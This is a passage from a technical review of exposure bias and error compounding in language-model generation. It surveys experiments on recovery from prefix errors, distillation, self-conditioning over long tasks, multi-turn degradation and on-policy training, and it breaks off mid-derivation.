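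Crowd workers also rated continuations from 0 to 5. They judged each continuation's quality before they saw the prefix, so that mistakes in the prefix wouldn't influence them, and then judged its consistency with the prefix. At 60 tokens, quality averaged 3.61 after real prefixes and 3.59 after generated ones, and consistency averaged 3.93 and 3.80. Across all lengths, the gaps were about 1% for quality, which is within the margin of error, and 3% for consistency. Neither gap clearly grew with length. Some of the consistency gap is probably unavoidable, since it is harder to fit a continuation to a prefix that makes less sense.

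### Do models recover?

He et al. suspected that the models recovered from their errors, which would explain why the errors did not accumulate. To test this, they damaged a real prefix by shuffling it or replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones, then let the model write for a while before measuring its output. The longer the model had been writing, the closer its scores came to those it achieved after an undamaged prefix.

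A translation system behaved similarly in a small trial. Forced to begin with three random tokens, it wrote "kids - ds i got a little scared of technology", which is correct after the nonsense at the start. But a translation system can always use the source sentence, whereas a model writing freely has only the text so far.

Random words are also unlike the mistakes a model makes by itself. In one generated prefix, the model placed "Angel of Death", a song from a 1986 Slayer album, on an invented album from 2004. It then wrote that the song came out as a single in June 2005. Most of these measures would count this continuation as a success because it is fluent and consistent with the prefix. But the single's release is also false, so the first mistake has led to another. As with the copying model discussed earlier, whether errors accumulate depends on the standard of comparison.

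### What a ratio near 1 leaves open

As He and colleagues admit, the word-frequency model described earlier would easily pass their test even though it produces gibberish, because the ratios measure the effect of changing the prefix, not the quality of the output.

An experiment with adversarial training supports the same conclusion. ScratchGAN is trained only to fool a second network, with no maximum-likelihood training. Its EB-C was mostly below 1, meaning that it predicted better after its own text than after the reference text. RankGAN, which starts with maximum-likelihood training, scored slightly above 1 but below a model trained by maximum likelihood alone. EB-C therefore varies with the training procedure much as the theory of exposure bias predicts. Yet ScratchGAN's creators acknowledge that it produces worse text than a model trained by maximum likelihood, so removing exposure bias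 did not lead to better text.

He and colleagues also gave an example of a model with a high EB-C. The sequences AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common in the real data, but the model begins with A 90% of the time. After an A it generates another A with probability 0.9, and after a B it correctly gives each letter a probability of 0.5. The total variation distance from the true next-letter distribution is therefore 0.4 after A and zero after B. Real sequences begin with A half the time, so the average distance over real prefixes is 0.2. Over the model's own prefixes it is $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$, so EB-C is $0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8$.

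They doubt that maximum likelihood would produce such a model. If it predicts better after B, they argue, it must have trained on more sequences beginning with B, and then it should also begin with B more often. But a model can generate a rare prefix too often and still continue it badly. In the two-letter language from the first section, only 1% of real sequences begin with b, so a model has few examples of how to continue them. Since forward KL penalizes it only lightly for spreading probability too widely, it may also begin with b more than 1% of the time.

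### GPT-2 with a fine-tuned copy as the judge

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. They tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 as the "oracle" that supplied the true probabilities. The smaller model received the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued each up to a total of 512 tokens. They computed the excess error, the percentage by which the model's accumulated KL loss is higher on its own prefixes than on real ones.

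| Decoding rule | Excess error | Repeated four-token phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, here 100. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.94.

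The excess grew roughly linearly with length. Arora and colleagues' percentages suggest that the accumulated error grows closer to linearly too, although they describe its growth as near-quadratic. If the excess under plain sampling rises steadily to 39% at the full length, it is about 20% at half the length. Doubling the length then multiplies the accumulated error by $2 \times 1.39 / 1.20$, or about 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. Even under greedy decoding, the factor is only about 2.5.

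### Repetition under greedy decoding

The greedy continuations show what a runaway error can look like. After a prompt about a naval blockade, GPT-2 wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, then kept repeating the sentence. Holtzman and colleagues drew attention to such loops in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), 43% of the phrases in a transformer's greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

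These loops involve feedback. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), a single repeated sentence in the prefix is usually enough to raise the probability that the model will repeat it again. The effect may be stronger for sentences that were already probable, which are the ones greedy decoding picks.

A model may repeat itself even if unfamiliar prefixes haven't confused it. Songs and lists contain repetition, so a model could learn from real text that a sentence that has appeared twice is likely to appear again. The decoding rule can then turn a likely repetition into a certain one. If the model gives repeating the last sentence a probability of 0.6 each time, plain sampling leaves the loop after 1.5 further repetitions on average, but greedy decoding never leaves, because repeating is the most probable choice.

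*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* also reports that the model repeats earlier words much more often than people do even when it predicts a single next token after a real prefix. Exposure bias can't cause this part of the repetition, because the model isn't continuing its own text.

Arora and colleagues argue that the decoding rule has no effect on the model's error on real prefixes, so differences between rules can't come from the model or its training. They attribute the repetition to accumulated error instead. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because changing the rule changes which of the model's weaknesses appear in the text, and those weaknesses could still come from training. Greedy decoding can also produce repetition when the model has no error, as when a perfect model of a coin biased toward heads outputs only heads.

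### Why the two experiments disagree

Length explains some of the difference. He et al. used prefixes of at most 100 tokens, while GPT-2 generated more than 400. But if the excess under plain sampling grew linearly to 39%, the model's loss at the hundredth token was already about 16% higher on its own prefixes, compared with the differences of 1 or 2% that He et al. found.

The choice of divergence matters. Suppose two tokens are equally likely after almost every prefix, and the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. But after one in 100 of the model's own prefixes, and never after a real one, one token has a true probability of 99% and the model gives it 0.01%.

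| Measure | Real prefixes | Generated prefixes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.109 | 9% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.005 | 0.012 | 130% |
| KL | 0.020 | 0.111 | 443% |

He and colleagues used the first two measures, which limit how much one terrible prediction can add, while Arora and colleagues used KL divergence, which has no such limit. The increases are also percentages of the error on real prefixes, and the four-layer transformer was already so inaccurate on those that even serious failures would hardly have changed the ratio. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence rose by 0.002 at 60 tokens, about as much as if one generated prefix in 300 had made its predictions completely wrong and the rest had done no harm.

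Using a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the oracle creates a different problem. It was fine-tuned to predict Wikipedia articles, and nobody knows how good its predictions are on text that no longer resembles one. The model being tested had no such fine-tuning, so it probably drifts away from an encyclopedic style even when it makes no mistakes. If it continues a passage reasonably in the style of a blog post while the oracle still predicts encyclopedic text, the KL divergence will be large. The real prefixes also weren't typical of GPT-2's training data, so the experiment doesn't really compare training with generation.

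Plain sampling is the only decoding rule in the comparison that draws from the model's own distribution, so its 39% is the figure to compare with the results of He and colleagues. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 gave the lowest excess error, even though it makes unlikely words more common and so should produce worse prefixes. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps the model avoid prefixes that end in loops, and they judged the text sampled at this temperature the most coherent. Their sample of it describes General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish", which never took place, so a low excess error evidently doesn't rule out false statements.

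The experiment by He and colleagues is the better test of whether models predict worse after their own text, because the model was trained on text from the same source used to evaluate its predictions. It gives good evidence that typical generated prefixes of up to 100 tokens did little harm to models of that period. It gives much weaker evidence about rare, severe failures or long documents.

### Measuring against a teacher

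Distillation is a cleaner way to run the test at a larger scale, because the teacher model can give next-token probabilities after any prefix, including one with the student's mistakes. If the goal is to imitate the teacher, those probabilities are correct by definition, so the test doesn't need an approximate oracle. The teacher may still continue a bad prefix badly, so the result measures how well the student imitates the teacher rather than the quality of the student's writing.

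Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, applied the excess-error measure to models that answer questions about images, with students of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters and teachers of 7 to 8 billion. On 1,000 held-out examples with answers longer than 100 tokens, they compared the student's KL loss on its own prefixes with its loss on prefixes the teacher had written. With standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%. A student fine-tuned only on the recorded answers gave a similar result, but this is harder to interpret because that student was not trained to imitate the teacher.

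An excess of 30% is far more than He and colleagues found, but the levelling off matters as much as the size. The student predicts worse on its own text by a fairly constant proportion, not one that keeps growing with length. Chen and colleagues also plot the total error and describe a gap between training and generation that widens with length, but a constant excess produces a widening gap too. If the loss is 0.10 per token on the teacher's prefixes and 0.13 on the student's, the totals are 10 and 13 after 100 tokens and 20 and 26 after 200, so the gap doubles while the loss per token stays the same.

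This is far below the worst case, an excess of 9,900% after 100 tokens. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic bound for distillation on the teacher's prefixes and describes it as "effectively proving" exposure bias. But an upper bound can't show that any real student model does this badly.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 30% excess without using a larger student by adding another loss to the training. At each position, the student proposes four possible next tokens and learns to match the teacher's prediction after each of them. Each of these predictions therefore follows a real prefix plus one token of the student's own. With this loss, the excess stayed within 10% of zero, and early in the text it was negative, meaning that the student matched the teacher better on its own prefixes than on the teacher's. These students also did better on benchmarks, which suggests that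 the percentage didn't fall merely because their loss on the teacher's prefixes rose.

#### A worse fit can mean less exposure bias

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* reports a case in which the student with the lowest error on the teacher's prefixes did not perform best. A student can learn from the teacher's full next-token probabilities (soft labels) or from a single token that the teacher sampled (a hard label). Although soft labels contain more information, when a 7-billion-parameter model taught a 3-billion-parameter one, the student trained on a fixed mixture of the two had an average benchmark score of 53.6, compared with 51.9 for soft labels alone and 52.5 for hard labels alone.

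Adding hard labels made the student match the teacher less well on the teacher's prefixes, but it reduced the additional loss on the student's own prefixes enough to make up for this. Choosing the student with the lowest error on the teacher's text would therefore have meant choosing the weaker one.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. Hard labels also made the student's predictions sharper, so it may have generated more predictable text, on which the two models' predictions tend to be closer. That could lower its measured exposure bias without making it better at continuing after a mistake.

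The explanation in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* is that some tokens matter much more than others. At a "bridge", the next token has to be right, as when a plus sign in a derivation must not become a minus. In a "garden", several choices will do, such as "great" in place of "excellent". To tell them apart, imagine forcing the teacher to write a particular token $a$ after a particular prefix $s$ and letting it continue normally. The sensitivity of that choice is

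$$\kappa(a \mid s) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{forced}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}}{P(s)}$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is the student's average loss on the resulting prefixes, with and without the forced token, and $P(s)$ is the probability that the teacher reaches $s$ at all. This is a prefix swap reduced to a single token. Computing it exactly is feasible only in small artificial tasks, and there the highest values were concentrated at the points where a choice settles the meaning of what follows.

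If ordinary text works the same way, an average over all positions can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one token in 100 is a bridge and a model gets 5% of them wrong. Then only one token in 2,000 is a serious mistake, too few to change a measure like EB-C much. But a derivation of 1,000 tokens contains ten bridges, and the model would get at least one of them wrong about 40% of the time.

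## Do current language models compound their own errors?

In a 2023 debate at New York University, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned error accumulation into an argument against language models in general. One of his slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. In the version that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct, "assuming independence of errors", is

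$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a per-token error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) expresses this as a half-life. The chance of success halves every $\ln 2 / e$ tokens, where $e$ is the error rate, or about every 700 tokens here. Brown University (2026) reported in April that LeCun still considers language models essentially a dead end.

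The formula gives the exact chance of an error-free text if the error rate after correct prefixes stays constant. As with the recovering and stuck models earlier, that chance doesn't depend on what the model does after a mistake, so the formula doesn't require errors to be independent or impossible to undo. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

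The assumption that errors are permanent matters more. Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that can go off track and has some chance of getting back. If the model leaves the track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.01, it is on track about 91% of the time, however long the text. With the same error rate, LeCun's formula gives a one in 22,000 chance of still being on track at token 10,000. His formula is more relevant to tasks like copying a password, where every character has to be right, than to writing a proof, where the writer can notice a false start and drop it.

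### Putting mistakes into the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested both assumptions on a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge couldn't cause the errors. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user supplies a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "drive" is 12 and "alone" is −5, the model should write 12 after "drive" and then 7 after "alone".

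The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not have reached that point until turn 69. Since a run counts as failed at its first mistake, earlier mistakes can't explain this drop. Qwen3-32B must have erred on at least 4.5% of turns, on average, while its history was still entirely correct.

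Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model added the right number to its previous total. A model that wrote 15 instead of 12, then correctly added −5 to get 10, would get credit for the second turn. One slip therefore doesn't make every later turn count as wrong, as it did for tokens in the copying example. Accuracy measured this way still fell as the conversation went on.

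A long conversation contains more text than a short one, and usually more mistakes. To separate the effects of the two, the experimenters replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many were wrong. If the history contains no errors, any decline between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. Changing the number of errors while measuring only at turn 100 keeps the length constant, so any difference comes from the errors.

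Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. Length alone reduced accuracy less in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the experimenters added errors.

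This experiment gives stronger evidence of feedback than the earlier ones with shuffled prefixes, from which models recovered, because a wrong total looks like a right one. However, the wrong totals are still not quite the model's own mistakes, and histories with mostly wrong answers are less common in actual use than in the experiment.

### Reasoning, checking and forgetting

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning, so the training seems to matter. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations.

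They also offer a more mundane explanation. The program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models didn't refer to their previous answers when they reasoned again. A model that ignores its last total has to add up the user's words again from the beginning, so it may have avoided its earlier mistakes without having to correct them.

Telling models to check their previous total was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks were so long that the models ran out of room and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

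Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma3-12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent part of the conversation, and it did better the shorter this window was. But a shorter window contains both less text and fewer mistakes, so this result can't separate their effects. Hiding old turns also suits this task unusually well, since the model needs only the last total from earlier turns.

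### Errors that rise for other reasons

An error rate can climb along a sequence even if no error causes another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, process a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to do a small sum, increase a counter by one and say whether the record's code had appeared before. Its own answers stayed in its history.

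In 20 runs, the error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for sums stayed at roughly 0.4 to 0.5%. Much of the increase came from the task getting harder, because some duplicates in the second half repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which couldn't happen near the start. For duplicates 5 or 40 steps apart, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also began to report new codes as duplicates. When Serval scored each run only up to its first error of any kind, the error rate for duplicates still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five errors is a small sample, but the model had no earlier mistakes to copy when it made them.

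The counter behaved differently when disturbed. In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to the model's count in one past answer, at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When the program stated the true count before each message, the model returned to it within two steps. In the original experiment, irrelevant text before every record made the counter fail in all 20 runs. On one of the two computers used, 5,072 of 8,000 lines then had the wrong count.

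As in the copying example, the number of errors depends on the standard. If a model writes 112 after an incorrect 111, the scoring by Sinha and colleagues would count the 112 as correct, but checking it against the true count would show an error.

### Wrong turns in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, looked for the same kind of failure in more realistic tasks. They had a simulated user reveal the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a word problem one piece at a time. In one conversation, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt. Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into one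 message restored 95% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then stuck to it. On code and maths problems, scores averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This doesn't prove that guessing early caused the failures, since models may also guess early on problems they misunderstand.

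Better evidence comes from a condition in which the user repeated everything in a single message after giving the last piece of information. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same information with no conversation before it. The remaining gap of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, since the model had all the information in both cases. However, the conversation's length could have lowered the score as well as the model's mistakes in it.

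Reasoning didn't help here. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the other models, and Laban and colleagues note that reasoning models' longer answers tend to contain more assumptions. So the immunity to past errors that Sinha and colleagues found in one family of models doesn't extend to every task. A model can easily recompute a wrong total from the user's words, but if it misunderstands what the user wants, that can shape how it reads everything that follows. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole effect to such misunderstandings, not to a lack of ability.

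The problem has shrunk only a little. In a later test by Laban's team, models from GPT-5 onward showed an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

In real conversations, the model's earlier replies cause problems less often. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had another model label 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found that 14.3% carried over something unwanted from an earlier reply, such as a bug, an invented fact or a misreading of the request. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This rules out length alone as the cause, but shows little else, because the unrelated text contained none of the original errors. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", recovering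 from an obvious mistake as the earlier models had recovered from random words.

Deleting the model's earlier replies helps in some settings but not all. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a method in which a second model rebuilds the task from the user's messages and discards the first model's replies. This raised GPT-5-mini's success on code problems from 15.8% to 64.4%, though the problems were chosen for their difficulty, which probably exaggerates the gain. When the second model could see the first model's replies while working out what the user wanted, results on two of three tasks were worse than with no intervention. In a test of agents that use software tools, dropping every earlier reply reduced success to zero, because only those replies recorded what the agent had done.

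### Evidence of recovery

A reasoning model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. One writer in the discussion of the blog post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that this alone refutes the claim that the chance of being wrong can only rise as the output gets longer. The argument is sound against the assumption that errors are permanent, but it doesn't show how often models detect their errors. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models struggle to detect their errors without outside feedback but can often fix an error once told where it is.

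The length of the tasks that reasoning models can now complete is hard to reconcile with LeCun's formula unless $e$ is tiny. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose values they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't manage more than six words without reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 with reasoning and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If no error could be undone, GPT-5 would have to make fewer than about one error in 10,000 additions, and each addition takes several tokens. The score doesn't show whether GPT-5 rarely made errors or often corrected them.

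Software agents provide a test on longer work. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate. On the tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model in February 2026, with a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

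Those two figures let us check the formula. With a constant failure rate, a model that completes 80% of 63-minute tasks would complete less than 5% of tasks lasting 14.5 hours:

$$0.8^{870/63} \approx 0.046$$

The estimate is 50%, more than ten times as high. Agents run their code, read the error messages and try again, so a mistake in the first hour doesn't necessarily make the work fail on the second day.

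Recovery is only one possible reason for the difference. Some short tasks may be beyond the model, and those failures are not evidence about slips in long tasks. The horizons also come from a fitted curve, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting that METR corrected only in March. Even so, the gap is so large that a constant rate of permanent errors seems to describe these agents poorly.

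Newer models still do worse on longer chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for working three-dimensional scenes, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score on one task at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar drop when it worked through the coding agent Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through another agent, Codex CLI. These results show that longer tasks are harder for the models, but not whether the models' earlier errors are the cause.

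Drift is easier to measure where researchers can compare many generated sequences with real ones. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) made this comparison for a model that generates stock-market messages one after another. The divergence between generated and real messages grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25, while the divergence between two sets of real messages stayed flat. Further training on real data left the growth about the same, which suggests that ordinary generalisation error is not the whole problem, at least in that market model.

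### Could copying errors be correct prediction?

A model that predicted real text perfectly would still show self-conditioning, even though self-conditioning looks like exposure bias. Suppose nine out of ten people who keep a ledger make a mistake on 1% of lines, and the tenth makes one on 30%. The chance of a mistake on the first line of a ledger is then 3.9%. If that line is wrong, the writer is probably the careless one, and the chance that the next line is wrong rises to 23%. If the first ten lines are correct, the chance of a mistake on the next line falls to about 1.1%.

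A perfect model of these ledgers would make the same predictions about its own output. It would match the true probabilities after every prefix, so its regret, as Arora and colleagues define it, would be zero. A model that ignored the earlier lines would predict 3.9% every time. It would have a higher loss but no self-conditioning, so better likelihood would make the effect stronger.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning resembles in-context learning, in which a model works out what to do from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at in-context learning, so the resemblance would explain why size helped with long histories but not with wrong ones.

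However, correct prediction doesn't raise the average error rate when each imaginary writer's rate is fixed. If the perfect model generates thousands of ledgers, the mistakes will cluster in some of them, but 3.9% of lines will contain a mistake at position 400, the same as at position 1. When a model's average error rate climbs along the sequence, it must be reacting too strongly to its own mistakes or handling long inputs poorly, unless real writers also get worse as they go on. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to compare the model's error rate after, say, five mistakes with the rate in human-written documents that already contain five. That comparison isn't possible for the lookup task, which has no human-written documents.

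Repeating a failed action is harder to defend as good prediction. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on commands that had just failed. With four possible commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it, even though the error message was in the model's context. A neutral reply that didn't mention whether the command had worked produced 83% of the effect, so the models were mainly copying text that was already there.

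After reading an error message, people usually change something, but the corrected command often shares most of its words with the failed one. Copying is therefore a good guess for nearly every token except the one that needs to change. A model could get that token wrong and lose very little likelihood, while the agent stays stuck. Deleting the failed command made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had led to the mistake. Replacing the command with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

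If a model repeats errors because real writers do, training it on more real text won't stop it, and the mismatch between real and generated prefixes isn't the cause. The training objective favors the line that a writer who had already made those errors would probably write next, but the user wants a correct line. This problem is closer to Huszár's criticism of likelihood as a training objective than to the original account of exposure bias.

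## Why training on a model's own outputs helps

Besides training a model on real text, developers often have it generate text during training and give it feedback on that text. This on-policy training often helps. If it helps because the model practices continuing its own text, the mismatch between real and generated prefixes must have been harmful. But on-policy training usually changes other things at the same time, so the improvement may have another cause.

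A model's own text teaches it nothing without feedback. Suppose a model with distribution $Q$ samples texts and then trains on them as if people had written them. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\nabla \log Q(x)\big] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{\nabla Q(x)}{Q(x)} = \nabla \sum_x Q(x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time will, on average, train on 70% yeses and stay where it is. A batch of ten answers might contain eight yeses, though, and then the model drifts. In an experiment from Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own answers made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The lab suggests that this kind of drift is the reason.

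Any improvement must therefore come from feedback, and the methods differ in what feedback they give:

| Method | Who writes the prefixes | Feedback | Usual direction of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | People | The next recorded token | Forward |
| Ordinary distillation | People or the teacher | The teacher's next-token probabilities | Forward |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's next-token probabilities | Either |
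| Expert corrections | The student, then an expert | The expert's next actions | Forward |
| Reinforcement learning | The model | A score for the whole text | Reverse |

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), a paper on restoring reasoning in heavily compressed models, separates two of these changes. On-policy distillation differs from ordinary distillation in which prefixes receive supervision, and from training on rewards alone in adding feedback at every token. We can learn about exposure bias from an experiment only if it changes the prefixes and keeps everything else the same.

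### Early attempts

Ranzato and colleagues proposed a remedy called MIXER in the paper that introduced the term "exposure bias". MIXER begins with teacher forcing, because an untrained model choosing among thousands of words would almost never generate anything worth rewarding. MIXER then has the model generate the last few tokens of each training sequence and rewards it for overlap with a human reference, measured by BLEU or a similar score called ROUGE. The generated portion gradually grows to cover the whole sequence.

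They also tested Data as Demonstrator (DAD), which, like scheduled sampling, keeps the recorded words as targets.

| Task | Teacher forcing | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

DAD achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain in translation, a quarter in captioning and none in summarisation. This comparison may understate the value of training on the model's own prefixes, because DAD's targets often don't fit those prefixes. But MIXER trained on the same kind of score that the experimenters used to judge it, so some of its gain may come from that rather than from the prefixes.

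Professor Forcing, from Lamb and colleagues, trains a second network to detect from the model's internal activity whether a prefix was real or generated. The model still trains on likelihood but also learns to make the two cases indistinguishable, without being given a target for its own prefixes. This improved long samples, and it also improved held-out likelihood on text and images. Held-out likelihood is measured only on real prefixes, so at least part of the benefit was regularisation, as Lamb and colleagues noted.

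Adversarial text models such as SeqGAN went further and used the second network's score for each finished sentence as the reward. Several papers reported that these models produced better text than models trained by maximum likelihood, and attributed this to the removal of exposure bias. Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that these comparisons ignored variety. They lowered the sampling temperature of ordinary maximum-likelihood models, which makes the text better but less varied, and found that these models beat the adversarial ones at every trade-off between quality and variety.

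Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias matters less than people had thought. Their result shows that the adversarial models' apparent advantage came from sharper distributions, which anyone can get by lowering the sampling temperature. It is weaker evidence about exposure bias, because a low temperature also keeps a model on prefixes like those it saw in training. The adversarial models may also have done badly because their feedback was poor, even if practice on their own prefixes was useful.

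### Hallucination in translation

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) looked for exposure bias in texts unlike the training data, where they expected it to be worst. They trained a German-to-English transformer on medical texts and tested it on law, computing, subtitles and the Koran. The model often hallucinated, producing fluent English unrelated to the source. For example, it translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

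They then fine-tuned the model with minimum risk training. For each source sentence $x$, the model samples four translations $\tilde y$, and the loss is their average distance from the human translation $y$:

$$\sum_{\tilde y} \tilde Q(\tilde y \mid x)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{BLEU}(\tilde y, y)\big)$$

where $\tilde Q$ is the model's probability, rescaled over the four samples. Training moves probability towards the better samples. The fine-tuning used the same medical texts, so it could not teach the model anything about law or the Koran. These are the results on the unfamiliar texts, with the share of hallucinations in brackets:

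| Beam width | Maximum likelihood | Minimum risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 BLEU (27%) | 11.3 BLEU (24%) |
| 4 | 11.2 BLEU (33%) | 12.0 BLEU (26%) |
| 50 | 9.4 BLEU (39%) | 10.9 BLEU (32%) |

On medical texts, where only 1 or 2% of translations were hallucinations, minimum risk training left the BLEU score almost unchanged (58.9 before and 58.8 after). A second version of the baseline, trained without label smoothing (a regulariser), hallucinated in 35% of translations at a beam width of 4. Minimum risk training lowered this to 29%.

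To find out why, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that the model gave to each token of the correct translation and to each token of an unrelated sentence from the medical test set. The correct translation's tokens were more probable only for the first few positions. After that, the unrelated sentence's tokens were about equally probable, given the earlier words of that sentence, so a wrong start was not penalized later. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the two sentences. The lack of a later penalty also explains why a wide beam increased hallucination. A wide beam keeps more sentences with improbable openings, and some of those end up more probable than the correct translation.

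The analysis is good evidence that the model relied too heavily on its prefix. But the unrelated sentences came from the model's own training domain and the correct translations did not, which would narrow the gap for any model. Minimum risk training also changes both the objective and the prefixes, and Wang and Sennrich had no control to separate the two effects. Putting random tokens in the prefix would have been a simple control. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones as perhaps the simplest way to reduce exposure bias.

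### Distillation on the student's own text

For a cleaner test, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, used distillation to vary the prefixes and the divergence separately. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation, starts with a student that already writes reasonably well and repeats these steps:

1. With probability $\lambda$, the student writes outputs for a batch of inputs. Otherwise, the program takes a batch from a fixed dataset.
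2. The teacher and the student both give next-token probabilities at every position in those outputs.
3. The program updates the student to reduce the divergence $D$ between the two.

With $P$ for the teacher and $Q$ for the student, the loss is

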